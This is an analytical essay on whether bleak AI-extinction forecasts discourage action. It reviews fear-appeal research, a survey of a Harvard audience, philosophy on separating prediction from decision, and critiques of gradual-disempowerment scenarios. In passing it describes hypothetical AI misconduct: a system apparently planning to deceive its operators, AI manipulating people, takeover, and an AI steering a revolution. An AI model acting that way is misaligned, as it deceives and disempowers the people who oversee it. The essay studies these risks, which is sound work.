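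*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people. It separated two beliefs that other researchers had often combined: response efficacy, the belief that an action works (for example, that a vaccine prevents tetanus), and self-efficacy, the belief that you can do it. Telling people that the recommended action worked made fear appeals more effective, but telling them that they could do it made no difference.

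Some of the messages cast doubt on the recommended action. One experiment, for example, told people that breast self-exams were less effective at detecting cancer. Bigsby and Albarracín did not find that including such discouraging information changed the effect of a fear appeal either. This counts somewhat against critics of fatalistic forecasts, who would expect the information to do harm. But failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding that there is none, and most of these studies measured only intentions or only behavior.

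For AI, response efficacy is the belief that a treaty would prevent a catastrophe, and self-efficacy is the belief that you can help to get one signed. Most people can easily get a vaccine, so telling them they can may add little. Getting rival powers to sign a treaty is much harder, so self-efficacy could matter more there. Bigsby and Albarracín also cite an earlier review by Sheeran and colleagues, in which studies that raised both beliefs had an average effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for studies that raised only response efficacy. Sheeran and colleagues selected studies that had succeeded in changing what people believed, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín looked at what the messages said, and telling people they are capable doesn't always convince them.

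It is also unclear how far this carries over to behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference between tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal.

### Citizens who learned more and hoped less

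These experiments lasted minutes, but a British project followed 41 people from September 2021 to January 2022 as they learned what it would take to reach net zero, the point at which the country removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* (Ainscough, Lewis and Farrow, 2024) describes the project's four rounds of online activities and day-long workshops. By the end, 16 participants were more pessimistic than before about Britain reaching net zero by 2050, and 9 were more optimistic. One participant said that "if you actually learn about Net Zero, you realise there's nothing".

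Most participants came to think that the government had the most power to act but wouldn't use it, because the necessary policies would lose votes and upset business. They saw little point in lobbying politicians, and few had protested or planned to. But they still made an effort themselves, and talked with pride about cutting their own emissions, even though they had agreed that individual changes would never be enough.

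These people were fatalistic about politics, and they put their effort into things they thought would achieve less. The five-step argument leaves out this kind of harm because it assumes that people either keep trying or give up. Someone who loses faith in an AI treaty might likewise keep working hard, but to make money before the jobs disappear.

The project had no comparison group, and it took place during a climate summit and a run of British political scandals, so learning about net zero may not have caused the pessimism. Twenty-six of the participants were unusual because they had already joined a climate panel or made large changes to their lives. The participants' pessimism may also have been accurate. Ainscough and colleagues point out that no major economy had adopted policies strong enough to limit warming to 1.5°C.

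Other research that Ainscough and colleagues cite found that people who think they can influence the government have twice the odds of joining an environmental march. But joining a movement can also make people feel more influential, and an unresponsive government can make them feel less so, as happened to some protesters in Hong Kong. People's sense of influence therefore depends partly on what happens when they act, which forecasters don't control.

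### Warnings about AI

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

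| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The jump in the median overstates the change. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 61% of participants chose the same range both times. Newcomers to the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

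The audience became more worried and slightly keener on doing something, which you wouldn't expect if the bleak forecast had made them give up. But 93% already thought the risk should be a global priority, and agreeing with that statement doesn't commit anyone to act. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, about half of them are missing from the results, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so his forecast is bleak but not fatalistic.

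The survey had no questions about whether respondents thought they could change the outcome or what they planned to do. When estimating the risk, they had to assume that AI companies would go on "largely unimpeded", so their answers are conditional forecasts. Someone who answered 70% might have thought that a treaty would cut the risk to 5%, or that it would make no difference.

A larger survey points in a similar direction. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it and, when choosing between imaginary sets of rules, more strongly preferred safety over innovation. If fear of AI usually led to resignation, they would more likely have shown weaker support for both regulation and safety. However,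 this is a correlation, and the choices concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so many people may have had dangers other than extinction in mind.

Trust in government made no difference to whether people supported regulation. This may be less encouraging than it sounds, because members of the British climate panel wanted their government to act but saw little point in asking it to.

### Which steps hold up

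The claim that fatalistic messages lower perceived efficacy has some experimental support, but the measured effect is small and comes from people reading one short article. Outside an experiment, people may hear for years, from scientists they admire, that AI will kill them. Repetition could make the effect much larger, or people could get used to the message.

Evidence, mainly from the fear-appeal experiments, also supports the claim that people do more when they think effort will work. But hopeful information has clearer effects than discouraging information. Hayes and Clerk's hopeful article raised support, while their fatalistic one didn't lower it. Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people that an action works helped, while casting doubt on whether it works made no detectable difference. A forecaster who leaves out the remedy probably misses a chance to win support, which is less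 serious than driving people to despair.

There is much less reason to think that a high probability discourages people by itself. The Harvard audience heard a very bleak forecast and became keener on action, and fear appeals worked best when a serious threat came with a remedy. The infectious-virus example shows that a higher risk can make some precautions less useful, but the forecaster can respond by naming an action that would still work. The earlier model in which people gave up once the published risk passed 75% remains a guess. Researchers could test it by giving people forecasts of 10%, 50% or 90%, telling half of each group that a treaty would greatly reduce the risk, and counting how many then wrote to a politician.

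Counting letters would matter because people's attitudes are a poor guide to how much effort they will make. The gloomy climate message increased sharing but reduced tree planting, so anyone who measured only sharing would have judged it a success. Which result matters more for AI depends on the goal. A campaign for a treaty may benefit more from publicity than from patient solitary work, while technical safety research needs people who will work on a hard problem for years.

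All of these studies also recruited members of the public rather than ministers, treaty negotiators or heads of AI companies. Officials have more power to act, so a forecast might discourage them less, but they may have stronger views about what rivals and voters will accept. Ainscough and colleagues cite research suggesting that elected representatives hold back from climate policies that affect people's lifestyles because they expect voters to object. The citizens on their panel had given up on politicians because they expected this reluctance.

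## Whether predicting can be kept apart from acting

Pessimistic forecasters accused of spreading despair can reply that what will probably happen and what we should do are separate questions, so people can predict an outcome accurately and still do all they can to prevent it. This claim is called separability.

An action is worth taking if the good it does outweighs its downsides. That good depends on how much the action lowers the risk and how much is at stake, not on how high the risk was to begin with. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Cutting the risk of extinction from 95% to 94% raises the number in which humanity survives from five to six. Cutting it from 6% to 5% raises the number from 94 to 95. Both actions save one future in 100, so both deserve the same effort.

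*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short forum post, adds that the future could be so vast that even a small chance of saving it is worth about as much as saving one planet's civilization for certain. ("EU" is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.) The post advises anyone who has just become much more pessimistic to feel the shock and then go on making decisions as usual. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, by a parent who isn't sure their daughter will reach adolescence, likewise treats what to believe, do, think about and feel as four separate questions.

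The overall risk can still affect which sacrifices make sense, though it doesn't make effort pointless. Someone who expects the world to end within ten years gives up little by emptying a pension fund to pay for safety research, but a lot by missing a year of their children's lives.

### Working on a problem you expect to lose

The idea that predicting can be kept apart from acting is hardest to accept when a forecaster expects failure whatever anyone does. In a 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard". He also called survival unattainable, and wrote that doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". That forecast is fatalistic, or very nearly so, yet he told his readers to keep working.

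He did this by changing the goal. If people couldn't save humanity, they could help it die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one point, however low they are. When an imagined reader asks whether dignity means accepting death and abandoning a hopeless fight, he answers "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up would not improve the odds.

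*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why Yudkowsky thought a new goal was necessary. People who care about an outcome but see no decent chance of achieving it often do nothing, instead of doing whatever has the best chance. Ideally they would change their psychology, but people rarely manage that. Yudkowsky thinks a more cheerful belief would be false, so he changed the goal instead. This concedes quite a lot to the critics, because people wouldn't need dignity points if they found it easy to keep prediction apart from action.

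The points are also a poor measure of value. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 earns about one point, and so does raising it from one third to one half. With eight billion people at risk, the first increase saves 80,000 lives on average and the second saves 1.3 billion.

The essay contains a more serious problem for separability, because on its account the overall probability of survival is a clue to how much good effort would do. Yudkowsky pictured humanity's chances as an S-shaped "logistic success curve", which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a year of work improves the odds of survival by 10%. If the chance of survival is 50%, that adds 2.4 percentage points. If the chance is 10%, the same work adds 0.9 points, and if it is 1%, only 0.1. Cutting the risk by one point is worth the same whatever the starting probability, but a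 year of work may cut it by less when survival is very unlikely or very likely. Yudkowsky adjusted his own effort accordingly. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed about 50% likely, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

The curve would discourage optimists too, because at a 99% chance of survival the same year of work adds less than 0.1 percentage points. But nobody has measured the curve's shape for AI. And with so many lives at stake, even a gain that small would be worth a year's work.

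Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked its name. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he wrote that "dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly looks for "outs", the few draws that could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come. One leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that hearing "all your plans will fail" from Yudkowsky had damaged their motivation. This is a single anecdote, but the experiments on bleak messages did not include specialists of this kind.

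Several readers replied that people facing AI, unlike card players, don't know what their outs are. Someone who wrongly believes that only one desperate scheme can save the world may carry it out and wreck better plans. Yudkowsky had warned against a similar habit of assuming something is true because everyone is dead anyway if it's false. Someone who makes four independent assumptions this way, each 20% likely, is planning for a world that has a 0.16% chance of being real. To act well, people therefore have to keep the bleak forecast in mind.

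An accurate forecast can also show people where to put their effort. In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. Its leaders were still not hopeful, but they thought policy and communications had a better chance of succeeding. *Too Late to Panic?* defends climate pessimists on related grounds. It finds vital lessons in the claim that it is already too late to avert a breakdown, partly because that claim dispels fantasies about what science and technology will do.

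### Predicting your own choice

Some people who forecast AI catastrophe also help decide whether it happens. When the head of an AI company puts the risk at 25%, that figure is partly a prediction of their own decisions.

Some philosophers think there is something wrong with such a prediction. The decision theorists Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that you can't sensibly assign a probability to an act while you are deciding whether to do it. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the idea with an argument about bets:

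1. You must choose between *a* and *b*, and you prefer *a*. Someone offers you a bet that pays $100 if you choose *a*.
2. You can safely pay any price up to $100, because you can buy the bet, choose *a* and collect.
3. If the highest price you would pay measures your probability, then your probability of choosing *a* is 100%.
4. But if you are certain to choose *a*, then *b* is not a real possibility and you have nothing left to decide.

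Levi concludes that people who are still deciding should not attach probabilities to their options. He claims that the numbers would be useless to them, not that they are unable to assign them. Spohn's other argument is that a decision maker picks the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may".

Suppose the head of an AI company is deciding whether to halt a dangerous training run. Her prediction that she will probably carry on gives her no reason to do so. An outsider may need that forecast, but if she used it as an excuse, she would be treating her own decision as something outside her control.

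The bets are the weakest part of the case. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, points out that offering people a bet on what they will do gives them a new reason to do it, so the price they would pay doesn't measure how likely they thought the act was before the offer. He also argues that such probabilities can be useful, because if you know you are very unlikely to choose an unattractive option, you can save time by not thinking about it much. And if you had good evidence yesterday about what you would choose today, you still have it when you start deliberating.

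Alan Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), and Vavova reports in *Deliberation and prediction* that he considers it "theoretically bankrupt". In one of his examples, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. If he can't put a probability on going to Iraq, he can't put one on his wife worrying either. The same would be true of everything else that depends on his choice. Likewise, a president whose decision would settle whether humanity survives couldn't put a probability on extinction.

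Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are harmless. An airport arrivals board shows no time for your flight while it is refreshing, and nobody concludes that the board is broken. In their view, a person who is deciding is updating in much the same way. She may still remember an old estimate of what she will do, but it has no authority while she is deciding. They admit that much of the dispute depends on what counts as a "credence", the philosophers' word for a degree of belief.

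Hájek and Rabinowicz seem right that people can estimate what they are about to do. But predicting that you will choose something is not a reason to choose it, and to that extent separability holds. This point affects little of a typical forecast about AI, because nearly all of it concerns people's own future choices and other people's present ones, which Levi allows them to predict. It matters most for the few people with real power over the outcome. If one of them is asked for a p(doom), two conditional forecasts, one for each option, would be more useful than a single number.

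### When confidence changes the result

A person's forecast sometimes affects how well they act. In *Is Life Worth Living?*, a lecture from 1895, the American philosopher William James imagined a mountain climber whose only escape is a terrible leap. The climber will make it across if he trusts himself, but if he dwells on his doubts, he will hesitate, jump in despair and fall. James concluded that the climber should believe what he needs to believe, because "only by the belief is the need fulfilled".

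Suppose confident climbers get across a gap 80% of the time and doubtful ones 30%. Either forecast will be correct if the climber believes it, as in the earlier model with a trap, so he can't choose between them using evidence about the gap's width. Even someone acting alone, then, can't settle the prediction first and decide afterward how hard to try.

James used the climber to argue against despair about life in general. He thought that surrendering to pessimism makes a bleak picture of life true. But his advice works only because the climber has no other way off the mountain and confidence improves his jump. Confidence wouldn't get him across a gap 30 meters wide. And if he could wait for a rescue party, confidence in an 80% chance could lead him to jump and die, since one leap in five would still fail.

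A safety researcher's confidence may help in the way James describes, by keeping the researcher at a hard problem for years, but the confidence itself does not change the AI system. An engineer who concludes that a system is safe because the company needs it to be safe has therefore misapplied James's advice.

Decisions that take years to carry out raise a different difficulty. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) considers what you should believe when you decide to quit smoking. You know that most ex-smokers tried several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good, and you have no special reason to think you will do better. Believing you will succeed goes against the evidence. But if you tell your friends "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail", you hardly seem to have decided, and you would have no reason to plan around quitting, for example by moving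 your dinner reservation to the non-smoking section.

Marušić argues that when something is up to you, practical reasons should govern your belief about whether you will do it. On his view, if it makes sense to decide to quit, you should believe that you will, even against the statistics, although your doctor, who isn't the one quitting, should go on doubting it. Someone might reply that you have only decided to try. In 3:16 AM's interview *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić calls this a non-starter for promises, and imagines somebody telling the person they love, "I promise to try to be faithful to you."

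Setting aside predictions about one's own conduct goes too far if it stops people from preparing for failure. A smoker who is certain he will quit has no reason to throw away the cigarettes in his drawer. Taking the relapse statistics seriously gives him one, without making him less committed to quitting. The same applies to an AI company that promises to stop if its tests reveal a danger. Its directors shouldn't accept failure as inevitable because companies usually break such promises, but they could use that record as a reason to give an outside body the power to stop them.

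Marušić's argument also covers only what is up to the person who decides. A researcher may be entitled to believe "I will keep working on this for ten years". That doesn't entitle the researcher to believe that humanity will survive, because survival also depends on many other people.

### When success depends on who else joins

Suppose five engineers could each give a year to a joint safety project. If four or five take part, the project cuts the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points; otherwise it achieves nothing. Anyone who stays out can work alone and cut the risk by half a point.

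Joining makes a difference only if exactly three of the other four join. If each of them independently joins with probability *q*, the chance of that is 4*q*³(1 − *q*).

| Chance that each of the others joins | Chance that exactly three join | Average cut in risk from joining | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.13 points | Work alone |
| 50% | 25% | 1.25 points | Join |
| 75% | 42% | 2.1 points | Join |
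| 95% | 17% | 0.86 points | Join |
| 99% | 4% | 0.19 points | Work alone |

The table does not include the overall risk of catastrophe, as we would expect if predicting could be kept apart from acting. But whether an engineer should join depends on her forecast of what the others will do. If she correctly thinks each colleague is only 20% likely to join, she should stay out. It would be unfair to call her a defeatist, because she is using her pessimism about her colleagues to judge how much good her own effort would do.

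But she is also one of the "others" in her colleagues' forecasts. If all five make the same 20% forecast, all five work alone and together cut the risk by 2.5 points. If four had joined the project and one had worked alone, they would have cut it by 5.5 points. None of them has reasoned badly, and more courage wouldn't help, because an engineer who joined by herself would waste her year. Predicting is therefore harder to keep apart from acting in a group, because each member can keep her forecast of catastrophe out of her decision, but not her forecast of what the other members will do.

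In his essay, Yudkowsky forecast that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. On that view, a company that stops by itself delays the catastrophe very little, however willing it is to make the sacrifice. Motivation is also not much use to individuals without coordination. A commenter on Ladish's essay expected 100 people who were each "playing to their outs" to do a lot of random things at cross-purposes.

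If the five engineers can meet, they can decide together whether the project goes ahead. Predicting the outcome would then be as odd as the executive predicting her own choice. Strangers and rival companies can do something similar with a conditional pledge. For example, each engineer could sign a promise that binds her only if at least three others sign. A pessimist loses almost nothing by signing, because if too few others do, she is free to work alone. Similarly, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialized countries to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Such pledges let people act together even if they expect little of one another, as long as they trust each other to keep the pledge.

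### Publishing a forecast is also an act

A forecaster who privately concludes that the risk of AI catastrophe is 80% has only made a prediction. If she publishes it, she has also acted, and her readers may respond by campaigning, despairing or hurrying to build AI first. She can't defend herself by saying that predictions are separate from decisions, because publishing was a decision.

An essay by Yudkowsky shows how a forecast can become an excuse. In one scene, a researcher finds signs that an AI system may be planning to deceive its operators, but the managers carry on anyway. They reason that the danger isn't certain, that rivals are close behind, and that nobody can do anything if the gloomy prophecies are true. Yudkowsky meant this as a prediction of how managers behave, but the prophecies they cite sound very like his own.

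Yudkowsky argues that even if publishing a forecast is an act, and forecasters care only about results, they should not lie to do good. If good people lie, he argues, others can no longer learn from what they say, and people who have been deceived about the danger will be hard to organize when a real chance of survival appears. He had tried for a while to avoid panicking people and didn't think it had worked. MIRI now also treats candor as a good default.

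Exaggeration has the same drawback. Suppose forecasters who believe the risk is 20% publish 40% to get people's attention. Readers eventually notice and start halving every figure they see. They will then take an honest forecaster's 40% to mean 20%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 80% can't convey that, because readers would take even a published 100% to mean 50%.

Honesty limits which numbers a forecaster may publish, but she can still choose when to speak and whether to mention what would reduce the risk. She is responsible for the effects of those choices, even if every figure she gives is accurate.

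In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas defended announcing doom because of its effects. He argued that when a technology could end humanity, we should give more weight to the bad prophecy than to the good one, because nobody has the right to gamble with everyone else's existence and because people often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it. He thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists if the catastrophe didn't happen, since they had raised the alarm to prevent it.

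Jonas's rule concerns how much weight a frightening possibility should have in a decision, so a forecaster who puts that possibility at 5% can follow the rule and still report 5%. But the rule gives little guidance when every option could lead to disaster. Someone who believes that AI is needed to stop the next great pandemic, for example, has a prophecy of doom about not building it.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy went further in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose title means roughly "for an enlightened doomsaying". He thinks the main obstacle to preventing a catastrophe is that people can know it is coming and still not believe it, because it doesn't seem real while it is only one possible future among many. He therefore proposes that we treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and let our horror move us to prevent it. He likes to retell a story by Günther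 Anders in which Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, puts on mourning clothes and grieves in public for the people who will die in tomorrow's flood. That evening a carpenter and a roofer come to help him build the ark, so that his grief will turn out to have been mistaken.

If a warning prevents the catastrophe, the catastrophe was never part of the future, and people who understand this may stop being afraid. Dupuy's solution to this paradox is to leave room for an accident. His model is nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because it believes war would destroy both, and the belief stays credible because a mistake could still start a war. The forecast has to be frightening enough to make people act and remain true enough after they act, which makes it a kind of fixed point.

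But a forecaster can say what Dupuy wants to convey without calling the catastrophe fixed. Suppose the risk would be 2% with constant vigilance and 80% without it. Saying so is accurate and gives people a reason to stay vigilant. Telling them that the catastrophe is destined is more dramatic, but it relies on them to work out that it isn't. Noah's neighbors managed this because they knew about the ark. Readers who are told that AI will kill everyone, and aren't told of anything they could help build to prevent it, may believe the forecaster.

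## The objection that forecasts treat institutions as fixed

Anyone who forecasts what AI will do in ten years also has to imagine the society around it. People who see a danger growing will probably react, so forecasters may be too gloomy if they assume that AI will improve every year while laws, voters and companies stay the same.

In 2016 Stefan Schubert called this mistake "sleepwalk bias". He thought forecasters too often picture people sleepwalking into disasters that they would actually try to stop. One of his examples was Karl Marx, who expected a bloody revolution because he assumed the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent it.

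Schubert suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. A forecaster can draw a line through ten years of AI progress, but can't use that method to predict what a parliament will do in 2031. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. A warning can be right even if the disaster never comes, but it looks far too gloomy to anyone who takes it for a prediction.

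For example, the audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk gave a median estimate of 70% on the assumption that nobody would get in the AI companies' way. That makes the estimate a warning in Schubert's sense, and anyone who quotes it as the overall risk is treating it as a prediction.

Schubert also saw why forecasters might prefer to blur the difference between a conditional forecast and a flat one. Everybody knows that people will take some action, so few are alarmed to hear that "there will be a disaster if nobody does anything", and a flat prediction of disaster is more frightening.

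A few examples don't prove a general bias, because it is also easy to find disasters that people saw coming and failed to stop. A proper test would need a representative sample of old warnings and a count of how many came true. Even when a disaster is averted, foresight may have had little to do with it. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but their standoff ended partly because the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised almost everyone.

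Schubert thought the bias was only one reason to lower an estimate, that other reasons might outweigh it, and that people who study existential risk might already have corrected for it. He also suspected that forecasters don't distinguish enough between kinds of disaster. People are more likely to sleepwalk into disaster if they can't see the danger in time, or can't do much about it once they see it, and AI could create either problem.

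*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) applied this objection to AI. Barnett noticed that people worried about AI often told stories in which humanity paid no attention to the danger and passed no serious safety rules unless a small group of researchers stepped in. Barnett expected substantial regulation even without such a group. A commenter attributed the stories to the politics of the San Francisco Bay Area, where this community has deep roots and where, the commenter thought, libertarians assume that government won't act. That might explain why people expect so little of government, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

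The objection applies only to forecasters who present an estimate as all-things-considered but have left out how people will react. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence, because a successful ban would not prove them wrong. It also doesn't apply to Ben, who put the risk at 80%, because he had already allowed for a one-in-seven chance of a treaty.

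### How common is the omission?

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, partly to see which material, economic, institutional and social conditions the papers took into account. They found that almost none discussed such conditions. Most treated AI as something that develops by itself, without mentioning chip supplies, financial bubbles, populist politics or the few companies that own the infrastructure.

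This is good evidence that academic papers neglected the subject, but Bareis and colleagues did their search in September 2024, four months before Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. They also left out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place. And a forecaster who adds social conditions may become more pessimistic. In one of the few papers that Bareis and colleagues praise for considering society, the author compares an out-of-control AI to corporate capitalism and thinks capitalism already manipulates people better than any human could.

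Optimists make the same omission. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers who promise a complete transformation treat AI as a magic solvent for "the dross and cruft of human institutions". These writers expect progress once institutions have dissolved and pessimists expect disaster, but both may be wrong about how easily that would happen.

### Feedback in one direction

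*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) contains the most detailed version of the objection. Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose control, mainly one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer cope. In her scenario, AI systems manipulate people, help attackers, spread surveillance, disrupt the economy and erode rights. Each harm leaves society less able to deal with the others, until a shock causes a collapse.

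Jedlička objects that the feedback in both scenarios is "exclusively" positive, meaning that it amplifies changes. In the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, for instance, companies that grow rich by replacing workers use the money to shape policy, which helps them replace more workers. Negative feedback would dampen the change. For example, after workers lose their jobs, angry voters might elect a government that taxes automation, and companies would then replace fewer people.

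Jedlička blames technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. His clearest example is a 2025 model in which AI improves itself without limit. Its creators acknowledge that it "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

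He then describes several ways in which society could change AI's course:

- **Interpretation.** People react to what they believe AI is doing. If a badly run company lays off a thousand people and the public blames AI, the political effect may be much the same as if AI had really taken the jobs. A backlash could therefore start before AI does much harm, or long afterward.
- **Mobilization.** Beliefs matter more once people organize around them. Marx's predictions inspired movements that tried to fulfil them and others that tried to stop them. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or independence because of it. Many of the people whose jobs are threatened are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the weavers who smashed looms in 1811.
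- **Lock-in.** Early choices can be hard to reverse. A British law of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and later railways had to live with the result. An AI company makes a similar choice when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because it can't take back copies that other people have downloaded.
- **Divergence between countries.** European welfare states may absorb job losses better than the United States, and China's ruling party can control both how companies use AI and what the public hears about it. Jedlička therefore doubts that every country would follow the same path to disempowerment.
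- **Attachment and resistance.** Some people will grow fond of AI companions and defend them. In one study he cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. Others will feel that AI is running their lives and will push back. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that seems to be under threat.

Only some of these would make the world safer. Lock-in can preserve a bad law as easily as a good one, and people who love their AI companions may vote against restricting them. Countries may also compete, which would put any careful country at a disadvantage. Jedlička shows that the future could branch in many ways, so any one detailed scenario is unlikely to come true exactly as written. But that doesn't mean the other branches end well. He gives no probabilities, so it isn't clear how much his argument should lower estimates of the overall risk.

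### Reacting before the machines arrive

Writers on AI use "singularity" for a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms the world. Jedlička proposes a "social singularity", the point at which people react to the approach of such AI strongly enough to change how AI develops. This could happen years before the technology is ready, and could even prevent the AI singularity. In that case, the prediction of a singularity would be self-defeating, because it would have helped make itself false.

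Ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't count as a social singularity. The alarm of September 2026, a month after his paper, is an example of the anticipation he describes, but it would count as one only if it redirected AI development.

Jedlička does not promise that societies will correct their mistakes in time. They have often done so, he says, but we should beware of survivorship bias, since a society that failed might not be around to study. A failed uprising could strengthen the people in power and delay change for decades. Revolutions surprise even their participants, and a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to start or steer one. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a revolt broke out.

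This last concession is a large one. If the revolt comes late enough, people may no longer have the means to win it.

### What pushback would achieve

Kulveit and colleagues raise the objection themselves, asking "Wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" They answer "Not necessarily," but they don't treat society as entirely passive, since they discuss several kinds of pushback.

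Governments have always had to worry about mass protests, and about police and soldiers who refuse to attack their own people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove both worries, because surveillance systems could detect unrest early and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers.

Another is redistribution, in which a government could tax AI profits and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. This would lift them out of poverty but give the state more power over them, because they would depend on its payments while it no longer needed their taxes. Regulating AI-made entertainment and news raises a similar problem, because it lets officials decide what citizens see.

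Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to learn. They say societies develop cultural "antibodies" against new dangers, as people slowly did with spam and online propaganda. This is negative feedback of the kind Jedlička says is missing. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could produce new dangers faster than people learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues go on to suggest remedies. Governments could track how many major decisions AI systems make, require human oversight of critical ones, tax AI revenue, and limit what AI systems may own. Citizens could have AI delegates to argue for their interests, and democratic procedures could become faster and more representative. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly "stopgaps", because the more profit a rule makes companies give up, the harder they will try to get around it. But they say it is still possible to intervene.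 The institutions in their scenario do change, though mostly for the worse.

Jedlička is right, though, that they say little about political conflict, and the order in which AI takes over different jobs could matter a great deal. A government can ignore a mutiny only once machines can do the soldiers' work. Before then, there may be years in which AI has taken many office jobs but people still drive the trucks, run the power stations and carry the guns. During those years, angry citizens would have a reason to revolt and a good chance of winning.

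*When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a blog essay, explains how people could lose political power by waiting. It argues that a group has a say in politics if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold vital work. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were too scattered to use that power. In France, services make up about 80% of the economy, yet workers in the rest can still bring the country to a halt by striking. In effect, office workers get their political power from truck drivers and dockers. If AI took over the vital work and people became fitness instructors and craft brewers, everyone might still have a job, but the government could ignore a strike.

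The blogger admits that this is hard to test, because democracy could look healthy until machines replaced the last vital workers. The essay's most likely explanation for a good outcome is institutional inertia. Retired people, for example, remain politically powerful because those with jobs and guns don't want chaos. On this account, institutions could save everyone by barely changing, so a forecast that assumes they stay fixed can be too optimistic.

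*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, is more hopeful about people's ability to respond. A slow danger gives them time to study it and more reason to act as it gets worse, and they could use advanced AI to help. The post also asks how the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could all lose control if honest AI advisers were telling them it was about to happen. These leaders would be few enough to negotiate with one another. The author guesses that, if engineers solved alignment, everyone losing power would be about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

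That is only partly reassuring, because leaders who act to protect their own power may do nothing to protect anyone else's. The same post also includes its best case for the opposite view, in which people don't want to know about the danger. They choose AI systems that play it down and treat warnings as attacks on their status. The few who insist on the truth use AI less, start fewer companies and lose influence. Society can't correct the problem because most people have chosen not to hear about it.

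### Institutions that were already weak

AI could also damage the institutions that are supposed to control it. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that institutions lose expertise when people hand machines tasks that need wisdom and skill. A regulator that relied on AI to judge AI companies might eventually have nobody left who could check the AI's work.

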